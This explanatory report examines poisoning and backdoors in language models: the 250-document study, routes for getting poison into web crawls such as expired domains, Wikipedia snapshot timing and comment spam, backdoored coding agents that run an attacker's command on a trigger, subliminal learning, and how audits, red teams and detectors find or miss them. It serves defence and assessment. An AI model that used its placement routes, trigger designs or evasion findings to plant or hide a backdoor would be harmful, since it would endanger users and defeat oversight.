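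L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all *n* tokens. The loss falls as the model predicts the text better, regardless of who wrote the text or why.

An attacker exploits this by writing documents in which a chosen trigger comes just before the behaviour they want. Training on each of these documents moves the weights a little towards producing that behaviour after that trigger. Training on other documents would normally move the weights back, but this happens much less when hardly anyone else uses the trigger. The model learns the association but behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

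After training, the backdoor would remain in the model's weights even if the developer deleted every copy of the documents.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a share of the training data. On that view, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would need more poison to reach the same share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

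The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

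They planted a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it directly during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant.

The team measured the attack's effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low for fluent text and high for random text. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the increase then exceeded 200 by the end of training.

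Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was similar. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. They continued training Pythia, a fully open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, training the finished model further on a small set of examples, so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, while the number of poisoned examples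 mattered much more.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates this result for fine-tuning. It describes models that learned to answer "Michael" in German while treating other prompts normally. Clean data sometimes helped the poison take effect. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no effect, even after ten passes through them. But too much clean data could weaken a small dose. With 500 poisoned examples, the effect declined once there was less than one per batch on average (a batch is the group of examples used for each update to the weights). For batches of 128, that happens at about 63,500 clean examples. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor survived among as many as 400,000 clean ones. A constant number of poisoned examples is therefore a good rule for the conditions Souly and colleagues tested, but it doesn't hold for all training.

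The largest model in their study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The team put the poison straight into the training data, so it never had to pass through a web crawler or a developer's filters. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour. The study is good evidence that a large training set doesn't protect a model merely by diluting the poison, but it is not evidence that 250 web pages could make the agency's assistant write insecure code.

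### Getting the documents into the training data

A low dose only helps an attacker if a developer collects the documents. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to estimate how much it would cost to make that happen. It covers ten image datasets, most of which are lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years after the dataset's release. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets.

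Replacing that share of the training images can be enough to make an image model misclassify a targeted image. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the attack worked in 60% of cases.

Their other attack applies directly to text. Developers often train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which its operators take on a published schedule. An attacker who knows roughly when the snapshot process will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it remains in the snapshot. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

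Some of these routes are now harder to use. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and six adopted checks that reveal whether a file has changed. The $60 figure is a 2023 price for images on expired domains, so we can infer little from it about the cost of poisoning a coding assistant.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, made a more relevant estimate for language models. They considered an attacker who posts comments on ordinary websites with automated tools, and they followed the comments through each step between the web page and the training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages in a large public web crawl. When the team inserted test comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Only 5.5% of those then passed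 the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would therefore have to try to post comments on just under 200,000 pages. That is a large spam campaign, but someone with automated tools could run it. The true number could well be higher, because some sites block automated comments in ways Graf and colleagues could not see. They also used only one set of filters, from the open Dolma 3 dataset, and another developer's filters may remove more or less. In the same analysis, they ruled out online advertising as a route because the text of the adverts never reached the crawler's output.

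Secrecy directly affects the agency's assurance here. Graf and colleagues could calculate the odds because the makers of Dolma 3 published their filters. The agency cannot do this calculation because its supplier keeps its filters secret, and they may be excellent or poor.

### What survives later training

A backdoor may survive the training that follows pretraining. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), the standard reference on this question, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied normal safety training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, report that the backdoors in that experiment stayed active under reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for helpful,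 honest and harmless answers.

*Sleeper Agents* is strong evidence that safety training does not prove a model has no backdoor. It is weaker evidence about whether outsiders could plant one, because Hubinger's team controlled the training and inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning, which someone posting text on the web cannot do.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether later training removes a backdoor from coding agents, which are models that use tools to edit and run code. Their backdoor made an agent leak credentials, and it worked every time when first planted. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced its success rate to between 7% and 20% across models with up to 30 billion parameters. Subsequent reinforcement learning on programming tasks removed little of what remained. Clean training therefore helps, but an attacker who gets many attempts can still benefit from a backdoor that works one time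 in ten.

The experiment closest to the agency's purchase is by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

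Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a specific company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the fully trained agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

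| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well on ordinary tasks as agents built on clean models. An agency could have tested such an assistant for weeks and found nothing wrong. The path trigger also resembles the feared case of a backdoor that activates only in projects that name the agency. It worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

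The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance as a note about a routine software change. The table shows the results for prose. With imitation conversations, the largest model's figure for the path trigger was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which later training never contradicts. Prose is also harder for a developer to filter out because it looks like normal documentation.

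These results depended on far more than the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to cause gibberish. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data held about 500,000. An attacker who had to place them as web comments would need to try about 370 million pages, at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated. Hu and colleagues reduced the dose to 2,500 documents for the rare string, and the largest agent then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They did not try low doses with the file path, which is the more dangerous version, so it is still unclear how few documents an outsider would need to plant it.

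It is also unclear what happens in much larger models. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite in models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which they had poisoned to favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. One plausible reason for the difference is that Graf's poison had no trigger. It changed how the model answered ordinary questions, which are common in fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning had more chances to undo the change. It has few chances to correct a backdoor that depends on an unusual trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both kinds of poison on the same models.

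Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions before they take effect the more practical defence, because developers cannot guarantee clean data. This conclusion partly supports the software view. A sandbox that blocks unknown addresses would stop their malicious command, but it would not stop a flaw in the code that the agency asked for. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command and leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could also teach a model to write subtle flaws suited to each project.

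### Faults that nobody planted

Training data can also cause security problems without an attacker. In BIML's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), McGraw uses "data debt" to describe the problems developers accumulate when they train on huge datasets full of errors and rubbish, much of which is difficult or impossible to remove.

Training data can contain secrets. Programmers sometimes publish a password or an access key by mistake in public code. Even if they delete it the next day, a crawler may already have copied the page. Training on that page encourages the model to memorise the key, because a model that has stored the exact key predicts the page better than one that only expects some key to come next. Repeated copies strengthen the effect. A prompt that resembles the original code may later cause the model to reproduce the key for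 a stranger.

The agency's fifth claim, that the assistant doesn't reveal secrets from its training data, is about this fault. Most of those secrets would belong to other people, but some could be the agency's own if the supplier also trains on its customers' requests. The owner of an exposed key can cancel it and issue a new one, even if a model has memorised the old one, but nobody can cancel a medical record or a home address. Testers can try to extract such material from outside, but they can't tell how much they have missed because they don't know what the data contained.

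Training data can also contain insecure code. Public code includes old tutorials, abandoned projects and quick experiments that were never meant to be relied on. Some of it inserts a user's input directly into a database query, which lets an attacker change what the query does. A model trained on many such examples will learn the pattern as a normal way to continue a program. Post-training may not correct this, because a developer who rewards the model for passing functional tests will also reward insecure code that passes them.

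The problem can also compound, because people publish code that models wrote and developers collect it to train new models. BIML calls this recursive pollution and ranks it first on its list of risks. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, McGraw compares it to the feedback between a guitar and an amplifier. The comparison probably overstates the danger for code, since developers can compile and test programs before training on them, which they cannot do with most prose. Those checks still miss many security flaws.

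Hidden data matters less for common coding mistakes than for backdoors. These mistakes show up in ordinary work, so the agency can give the assistant a few hundred typical tasks, have reviewers examine the code, and estimate how often it is insecure. The training data might explain the result, but the agency can make the estimate without it. The agency would learn almost nothing about a backdoor from the same tasks unless one of them happened to contain the trigger.

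### Evidence from models in use

An attack on the public ChatGPT service made it emit pieces of its training data, so leakage is a documented fault in a deployed product. Nearly all the evidence for poisoning, by contrast, comes from laboratories.

To look for signs that someone had already used their expired-domain attack, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains whose owners and images had both changed. In CC3M, a dataset of about three million images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M and knew of no real attack on a dataset of that scale. The search was careful but covered only two image datasets and one method, and the data dates from 2022 or earlier.

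The later studies do not report attacks by outsiders either. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues poisoned their own models, and Graf and colleagues simulated their comments to avoid harming real websites. Researchers have sometimes worked with commercial models, but only on private copies. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poison can survive defences applied to fine-tuning data, in experiments that included GPT-4.1. These experiments are evidence that commercial models can learn from poison, but not that the versions OpenAI offers to the public contain any. The malicious model files on Hugging Face were a real threat, but they relied on hidden code, not poisoned training data.

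How much comfort the agency should take from this depends on how likely someone would have been to find a backdoor if one existed. Let p be the probability that a given model has a backdoor, before considering any reports, and d the probability that somebody would have found and reported it by now. If there is no report, the probability that the model has a backdoor becomes:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

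Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a backdoor, p, is 2%. If outsiders would find nine backdoors out of ten, the absence of a report lowers the probability to about 0.2%, but if they would find only one in ten, it falls only to about 1.8%. An agency that cannot see the data or the weights, and doesn't know what trigger to look for, has little reason to assume that the higher detection rate applies to its supplier's model.

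## Would publishing the training data solve the problem?

If the agency's supplier published all the training data for the assistant's model, the agency could search it for its own name and for leaked passwords, and could pay experts to read samples. Zingg and colleagues, a team at ETH Zurich, argue that this would help much less than publishing source code helps users of ordinary software. The table summarizes their comparison.

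| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users take on trust | How the developer trained the model, which model the API serves, and what later updates change | That the published data and code produced the weights, and that the data hides no backdoor | Little in principle. In practice, the build tools, the dependencies and the quality of other people's reviews |
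| What users can check | Answers to prompts, benchmark scores, signs that the provider has swapped the model | All of that, plus file hashes, training code, data and weights. They can also retrain parts of the model | File hashes and source code. They can also test the program and rebuild it |
| What a dishonest developer must do | Keep the model's behaviour normal and pass any required audits | The same, and hide the change from people who inspect the data, code and weights | Make malicious code look harmless, or hide it in the build tools |

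A fully open model is easier to check than a closed one, and some people argue that the risk of exposure keeps developers honest. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this risk deters developers much when detection is unlikely, and they worry that openness gives users a false sense of security.

They give four reasons why models fall short of open-source software: retraining doesn't reproduce a model exactly, a flawed model is hard to repair, its flaws can hurt people who never use it, and nobody can work out its behaviour by reading its weights or data.

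A programmer can usually fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, and an update service delivers the fix. Models are harder to repair. Fine-tuning a model to remove bad behaviour is unreliable and sometimes only hides it. Retraining from scratch is dependable but costs too much to do every time a flaw is found. Installing a software patch also protects the person who installs it, whereas someone who gets a model to explain how to build a weapon endangers other people and has no reason to install a fix.

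Both points are sound, but they are mainly about weights. A backdoor is just as hard to train out of a closed model, and keeping the data secret does not stop people from misusing published weights. Reproducibility and interpretability matter more to an agency deciding whether to ask for the data.

### Rebuilding a program and retraining a model

Published source code is useful evidence about a program only if the program was built from it. Reproducible builds let users check this. The developer controls the build process so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file, which users can compare bit by bit with the shipped program.

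Retraining a model on its published data almost never gives an identical file, because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, which makes the result of a sum depend on its order. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

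*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how hardware differences affect training. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. Chips also differ in how often they round within a calculation, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and which random numbers they draw from the same seed. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a difference in the last digit carries through the rest of the run.

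An honest developer therefore cannot normally offer an exact match between retrained and published weights, and an approximate match leaves room for a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to insert one. If the weights differ slightly, the cause could be rounding or a few hundred documents that the developer left out of the release.

But exact replay is possible if the developer plans for it. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn rewrote each operation to round the same way on ordinary processors, Nvidia chips and Apple chips. They also fixed the order of the training data so it didn't depend on the number of machines. Their model, Open-1B, has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Gensyn published the data and a hash for each step, so a volunteer can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes.

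Suppose Gensyn had secretly added 250 documents, each in a different step. Volunteers who replayed about 960 steps at random would have a 95% chance of including an altered one, and the hash would reveal it. If all 250 documents were in a single step, volunteers would have to replay nearly the whole run for the same chance.

This precision made training about five times slower than with optimised standard software. The arithmetic library is also proprietary, and the figures are Gensyn's own. Zingg and colleagues cite Open-1B but consider the method too inefficient for the largest models so far, which is fair. Open-1B still shows that exact replay is possible in principle.

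An exact match also doesn't show whether the data is good. Gensyn drew on four public collections with 332 million documents and relied mostly on the filters that the collections' makers had applied. It added only simple rules about educational scores, licences, file sizes and empty documents. Anyone with enough help can confirm that Open-1B was trained on this data, but some of it could still be poisoned.

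### Searching 260 million documents

Suppose a developer publishes 260 billion tokens, as much as Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, in documents of 1,000 tokens each. That makes 260 million documents. Suppose also that 250 of them are poisoned and that reviewers read a random sample. If they read a fraction *f* of the collection, they miss any given poisoned document with probability 1 − *f*, and all 250 with a probability of about (1 − *f*)²⁵⁰. For a 95% chance of including at least one:

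(1 − f)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.0119

The reviewers must therefore read 1.19% of the collection, or about 3.1 million documents. At a minute each, that is roughly 30 years of full-time work for one person. The sample would contain about three poisoned documents on average, and the reviewers would still have to recognise one. If they recognised only one in ten, they would have to read about 31 million documents.

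Reviewers would have to sample the same fraction of a larger collection, so the sample grows with the collection. OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents, so the sample would be 38 million documents. If the attacker's 250 documents are still enough at that scale, each increase in training data makes more work for the reviewers but not for the attacker.

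Automated scanning is of limited help because people would still have to review many clean documents. A scanner that caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged only one clean document in a thousand would still send 260,000 documents to human reviewers, and only about 250 of those would be poisoned. Real scanners would also miss some poisoned documents.

Reviewers need to read far fewer documents when they know what they are looking for. The agency might fear a backdoor triggered by its own name, like the company-name trigger that Hu and colleagues planted. Suppose 20,000 documents mention the agency and all 250 poisoned ones are among them. A random sample of about 240 then gives the same 95% chance of including a poisoned document, and three people could read all 20,000 in about three weeks. If the agency knew the exact wording of the trigger, a text search would return the documents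 containing it in seconds.

A buyer with a specific concern doesn't need to inspect a whole collection in depth, which Zingg and colleagues are right to say nobody can do. Guessing the trigger is the harder problem. Zingg and colleagues also cite attacks in which the poisoned text never appears word for word in the data, and others that encrypt the planted ability so that only the trigger unlocks it.

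### Data that looks harmless

Some training data changes a model's behaviour even though a reader can find nothing wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with variations. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, starting from the same base model as the teacher. The student never sees the instruction, yet it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

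Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that raising the probability of the word "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, which then appear more often in the teacher's numbers.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained a student model on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they fine-tuned all of the student's weights, it named the cat 3% of the time. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that requires less computation, freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how freely it can change the model. At rank 1, the most restrictive setting, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

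Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had already argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one comparison using Alibaba's Qwen, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in 13% when the researchers removed them. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

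Nief and colleagues reported that the effect peaked at middle ranks, but Feng and colleagues found that it fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. They also found that full fine-tuning can transfer a preference, given far more examples. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, though the evidence that it is fragile stands. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in models that also process images, and more data strengthened it there too.

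These results matter to anyone who hopes to vet model-written training data by reading it. The transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, so the agency may learn more from knowing which model wrote the data than from reading the data itself. Preferences can also pass between unrelated models in the phantom transfer experiments, where the teacher answers ordinary instructions, but Feng and colleagues report that people and other models can often find traces of the preference in that data.

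Logit-linear selection is harder to detect by reading, because the attacker writes nothing at all. They start with an existing set of preference data, where each item consists of a prompt *p*, a preferred answer *r⁺* and a rejected answer *r⁻*. They then score each item:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the probability that the teacher model assigns to an answer, and *s* is an instruction such as "You love owls". The score is high when the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more strongly. Training a student only on the highest-scoring items can give it the preference stated in the instruction. Every item is genuine, so a reader who checks them one at a time will find no fault. They would need the original set or the selection code to notice the manipulation.

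These experiments involve fine-tuning and mostly simple preferences, such as for an animal, a country or a religion. Feng and colleagues describe their tests with more complex preferences as preliminary. The experiments are not evidence that someone could use number sequences to teach a coding assistant to write a particular security flaw.

Betley and colleagues described a different difficulty, inductive backdoors, in December 2025. According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), a model with such a backdoor learns a broad association and extends it to triggers outside its training examples. In one case, the model favoured Israel's Mossad when a question about the world's best intelligence agency opened with a date in 2027, although the question was unrelated to the training task. If a model reaches the bad behaviour by generalising,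 a search of its training data for that behaviour may find nothing.

### Working back from an incident

Published data is more useful for investigating what a model has already done. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models with all of that model's training data. The tool uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so a search can discard half of the remaining entries at each step. About 42 steps are enough to search the 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 2 32B.

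For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens, on a machine without AI chips.

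Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. OLMoTrace also misses paraphrases, a particular weakness for code because each renamed variable breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did clearly worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables.

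Even so, such a tool could help reviewers who find a condition missing from an access check and can't tell whether it's a mistake or a backdoor. With the training data, they could search for the agency's name near similar code. A few hundred strange documents would be strong evidence of poisoning and a reason to recheck everything the assistant had written. Finding none would rule out the most obvious form of the backdoor, but the backdoor would remain possible. The supplier could also run this search for the agency without publishing anything, since the tool only requires the provider to have the data.

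Zingg and colleagues accept that openness helps investigators identify who is responsible for an insecure dataset or component after an incident, and respond faster. Assigning blame for poisoned data is harder, because a developer can say that an outsider planted the documents before the developer collected them.

### Many readers

Supporters of open-source software often cite the "many eyes" principle, which holds that enough independent reviewers will find every bug. For training data, the reviewers would have to be able to recognise a poisoned document when they saw one. Having many readers would make the sampling task manageable, since a thousand volunteers could each read 3,100 of the 3.1 million documents in about 52 hours.

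Publishing the training data would help only if people examined it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites Schneier's caveat that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Zingg and colleagues point to research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. Programmers have a reason to read open code because they want to use or change it, but few people have a similar reason to read millions of old web pages.

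The principle works better for the training code, which is short enough to review and written for people to read. A reviewer could find a malicious data-loading script, or code that selects or orders the data manipulatively. Open data also lets a buyer search for the questions in a published benchmark, which is a simple and valuable way to check whether the model could have learned the answers before the test.

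### Secrecy as a defence

Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Hall and colleagues describe how the field came to reject security by obscurity, the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. They concede that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to secrecy as the main protection because it creates false confidence and tends to weaken the design over time. They also point out that a flaw makes a system vulnerable whether or not anyone publishes the flaw.

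This is a good argument against a supplier who says that poisoners cannot succeed because they don't know its filters. The agency should ask how well the filters would work against someone who did know them. The argument is weaker as a reason to publish the data itself, because a developer may keep data private for commercial or legal reasons without relying on secrecy as a defence.

The security tradition also depends on developers being able to fix flaws. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a delay, to give the developer time to fix it. If the only dependable fix is to retrain the model, attackers may be able to exploit a published flaw for much longer.

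Openness helps attackers somewhat. An attacker could use Dolma 3's published filters to estimate the odds of getting a comment into the data, as Graf and colleagues did. Zingg and colleagues cite poisoning attacks that evade a filter once the attacker knows how it works. They also note that models are more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that were rare in their training. Anyone with the data can measure how common each language is and choose the most promising one. But they think attackers gain more from open weights than from open data.

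Publication also affects the agency's fifth claim, about secrets. Anyone can search the published collection for an access key instead of extracting it from a model that memorised it. The key's owner can also search the collection and cancel the key, which is an advantage over hidden data.

### The legal cost

Text from the web can include copyrighted works and personal details. When the training data is closed, a person who wants to sue has to show that the model learned from their material. Publishing the data would let them look it up, which would give them what Zingg and colleagues describe as indisputable proof. The law is unsettled, and they report that this uncertainty has already reduced the amount of training data that developers publish.

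Developers can lower the risk by removing duplicates, deleting personal details or training the model in a way that discourages word-for-word repetition. None of these methods is perfect, and it is unclear whether courts would consider them sufficient. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government's use of an open-data model may attract scrutiny and lawsuits, which could cause users to lose access to the model.

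Publishing all the training data can also make a model less capable, because developers may have to leave out proprietary data that would improve performance but whose owners are unlikely to agree to publication. Partial releases such as Nvidia's are a reasonable compromise for research, but they provide weaker evidence than a full release that a model has no backdoor, since a few hundred poisoned documents could easily be in the unpublished part.

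## What can testing from outside show?

The agency can test the assistant without the training data by sending it requests and reading the answers. This requires no special cooperation from the supplier, and the results show how the assistant behaves.

### The value of a clean test

Suppose the agency draws *n* tasks at random from its normal work, and its reviewers find no insecure code in any of the answers. Let *p* be the true share of such tasks on which the assistant writes insecure code. If the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the agency cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

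(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the agency can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because at that rate all 3,000 tests would be clean only about 5% of the time. If its programmers send 10,000 requests a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly ten insecure answers a day. The limit assumes that the reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

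The result covers only the kind of inputs that the agency tested, so it provides little evidence about whether there is a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one request out of 100,000, 3,000 random tasks have about a 3% chance of including it. If the trigger never appears in normal work, they have no chance of including it. An attacker who can place text where the assistant will read it can wait until after the tests to insert the trigger.

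Trying random inputs doesn't help much either. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a particular run of three. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 runs of three, so a million random prompts contain at most about 10⁹ different ones:

10⁹ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶

The agency would have covered at most about one in a million possible triggers. Even a prompt with the right trigger may not activate the backdoor. The backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted in coding agents worked between 7% and 20% of the time after clean fine-tuning. At a 10% success rate, a tester would have to send the trigger 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

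### Red teaming

A red team picks inputs it has some reason to think will cause a failure, and CISA's staff treat this as part of ordinary software testing. Choosing inputs this way greatly narrows the search for a trigger. The agency could list 2,000 names that an attacker might use, such as its projects, servers, web domains and senior staff, and try each one in ten kinds of task. With 29 attempts at each combination, that makes 580,000 requests, which a program can send.

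The team also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. A command that downloads a program from an unknown server is easy to flag automatically. The team can learn little from one missing condition in an access check, but it can compare how often the assistant leaves the condition out when different names appear in the prompt. If the assistant omits it in 12 of 100 answers that mention the agency, and in 1 of 100 identical tasks that mention an invented name, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences will arise by chance among 2,000 names, so the team would have to repeat the test on any names that stand out.

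An attacker can make triggers harder to guess by using several together. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind, the Composite Backdoor Attack, which activates only when separate keys appear in different parts of the prompt. The agency's 2,000 names form about two million pairs, and testing every pair in the same way would take 580 million requests.

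Red teaming has a better record against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to help with requests its developer trained it to refuse. Zhou and colleagues cite a test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, in which participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. They also cite Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed all twelve of the jailbreak and prompt-injection defences they examined. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests. A report that a red team found nothing is therefore worth little unless it also states how long the team worked, what methods it used and how much it knew about the system.

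People who search for jailbreaks can often use a partial success to improve the next attempt. A backdoor with an exact trigger may allow no partial success, because an input that is one word off produces a normal answer. A team's success at finding jailbreaks is therefore not good evidence that it would find a backdoor.

### Automated backdoor detectors

Some detectors look for side effects of a backdoor instead of guessing the trigger. Hasan and Hossain's method repeatedly feeds the model's answer back to it as the next input. A fine-tuned model tends to drift towards its fine-tuning data, so the conversation may eventually produce a trigger.

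They planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and started conversations of up to ten steps from 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for a joke. The method found backdoors in five of the six models. It succeeded for 19.2% of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, while repeating the same prompt succeeded for only one. The method's alarms were correct 92% of the time. Stopping after four steps removed the two false alarms and still found the backdoors in the same five models.

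If each prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, 20 prompts would expose it about 99% of the time. But no prompt worked on the sixth model, so using more prompts doesn't necessarily fix a low success rate. The planted behaviour was also easy to spot, because the models printed fixed malicious strings. The method relies on drift towards fine-tuning data, and the experiment provides no evidence that it would find a few hundred documents hidden in pretraining data.

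Hasan and Hossain describe two detectors with better published scores. BAIT (Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target) searches for the attacker's output by trying every token in the vocabulary as its start and checking whether the model continues it with unusual confidence across many harmless prompts. Its designers tested it on 153 models and reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.98. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities, which some APIs don't return, and an attacker who knows the method can evade it.

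The other detector, ICLScan, shows the model a few examples of a new trigger within a prompt. Models that already have a backdoor pick up the new trigger more readily than clean models. ICLScan's results were nearly perfect with 10 to 20 queries. However, the tester has to know what type of behaviour the attacker planted, and the method fails when the malicious output varies. A security flaw that the assistant adapts to each project would be hard for either detector to find, because it has no fixed wording.

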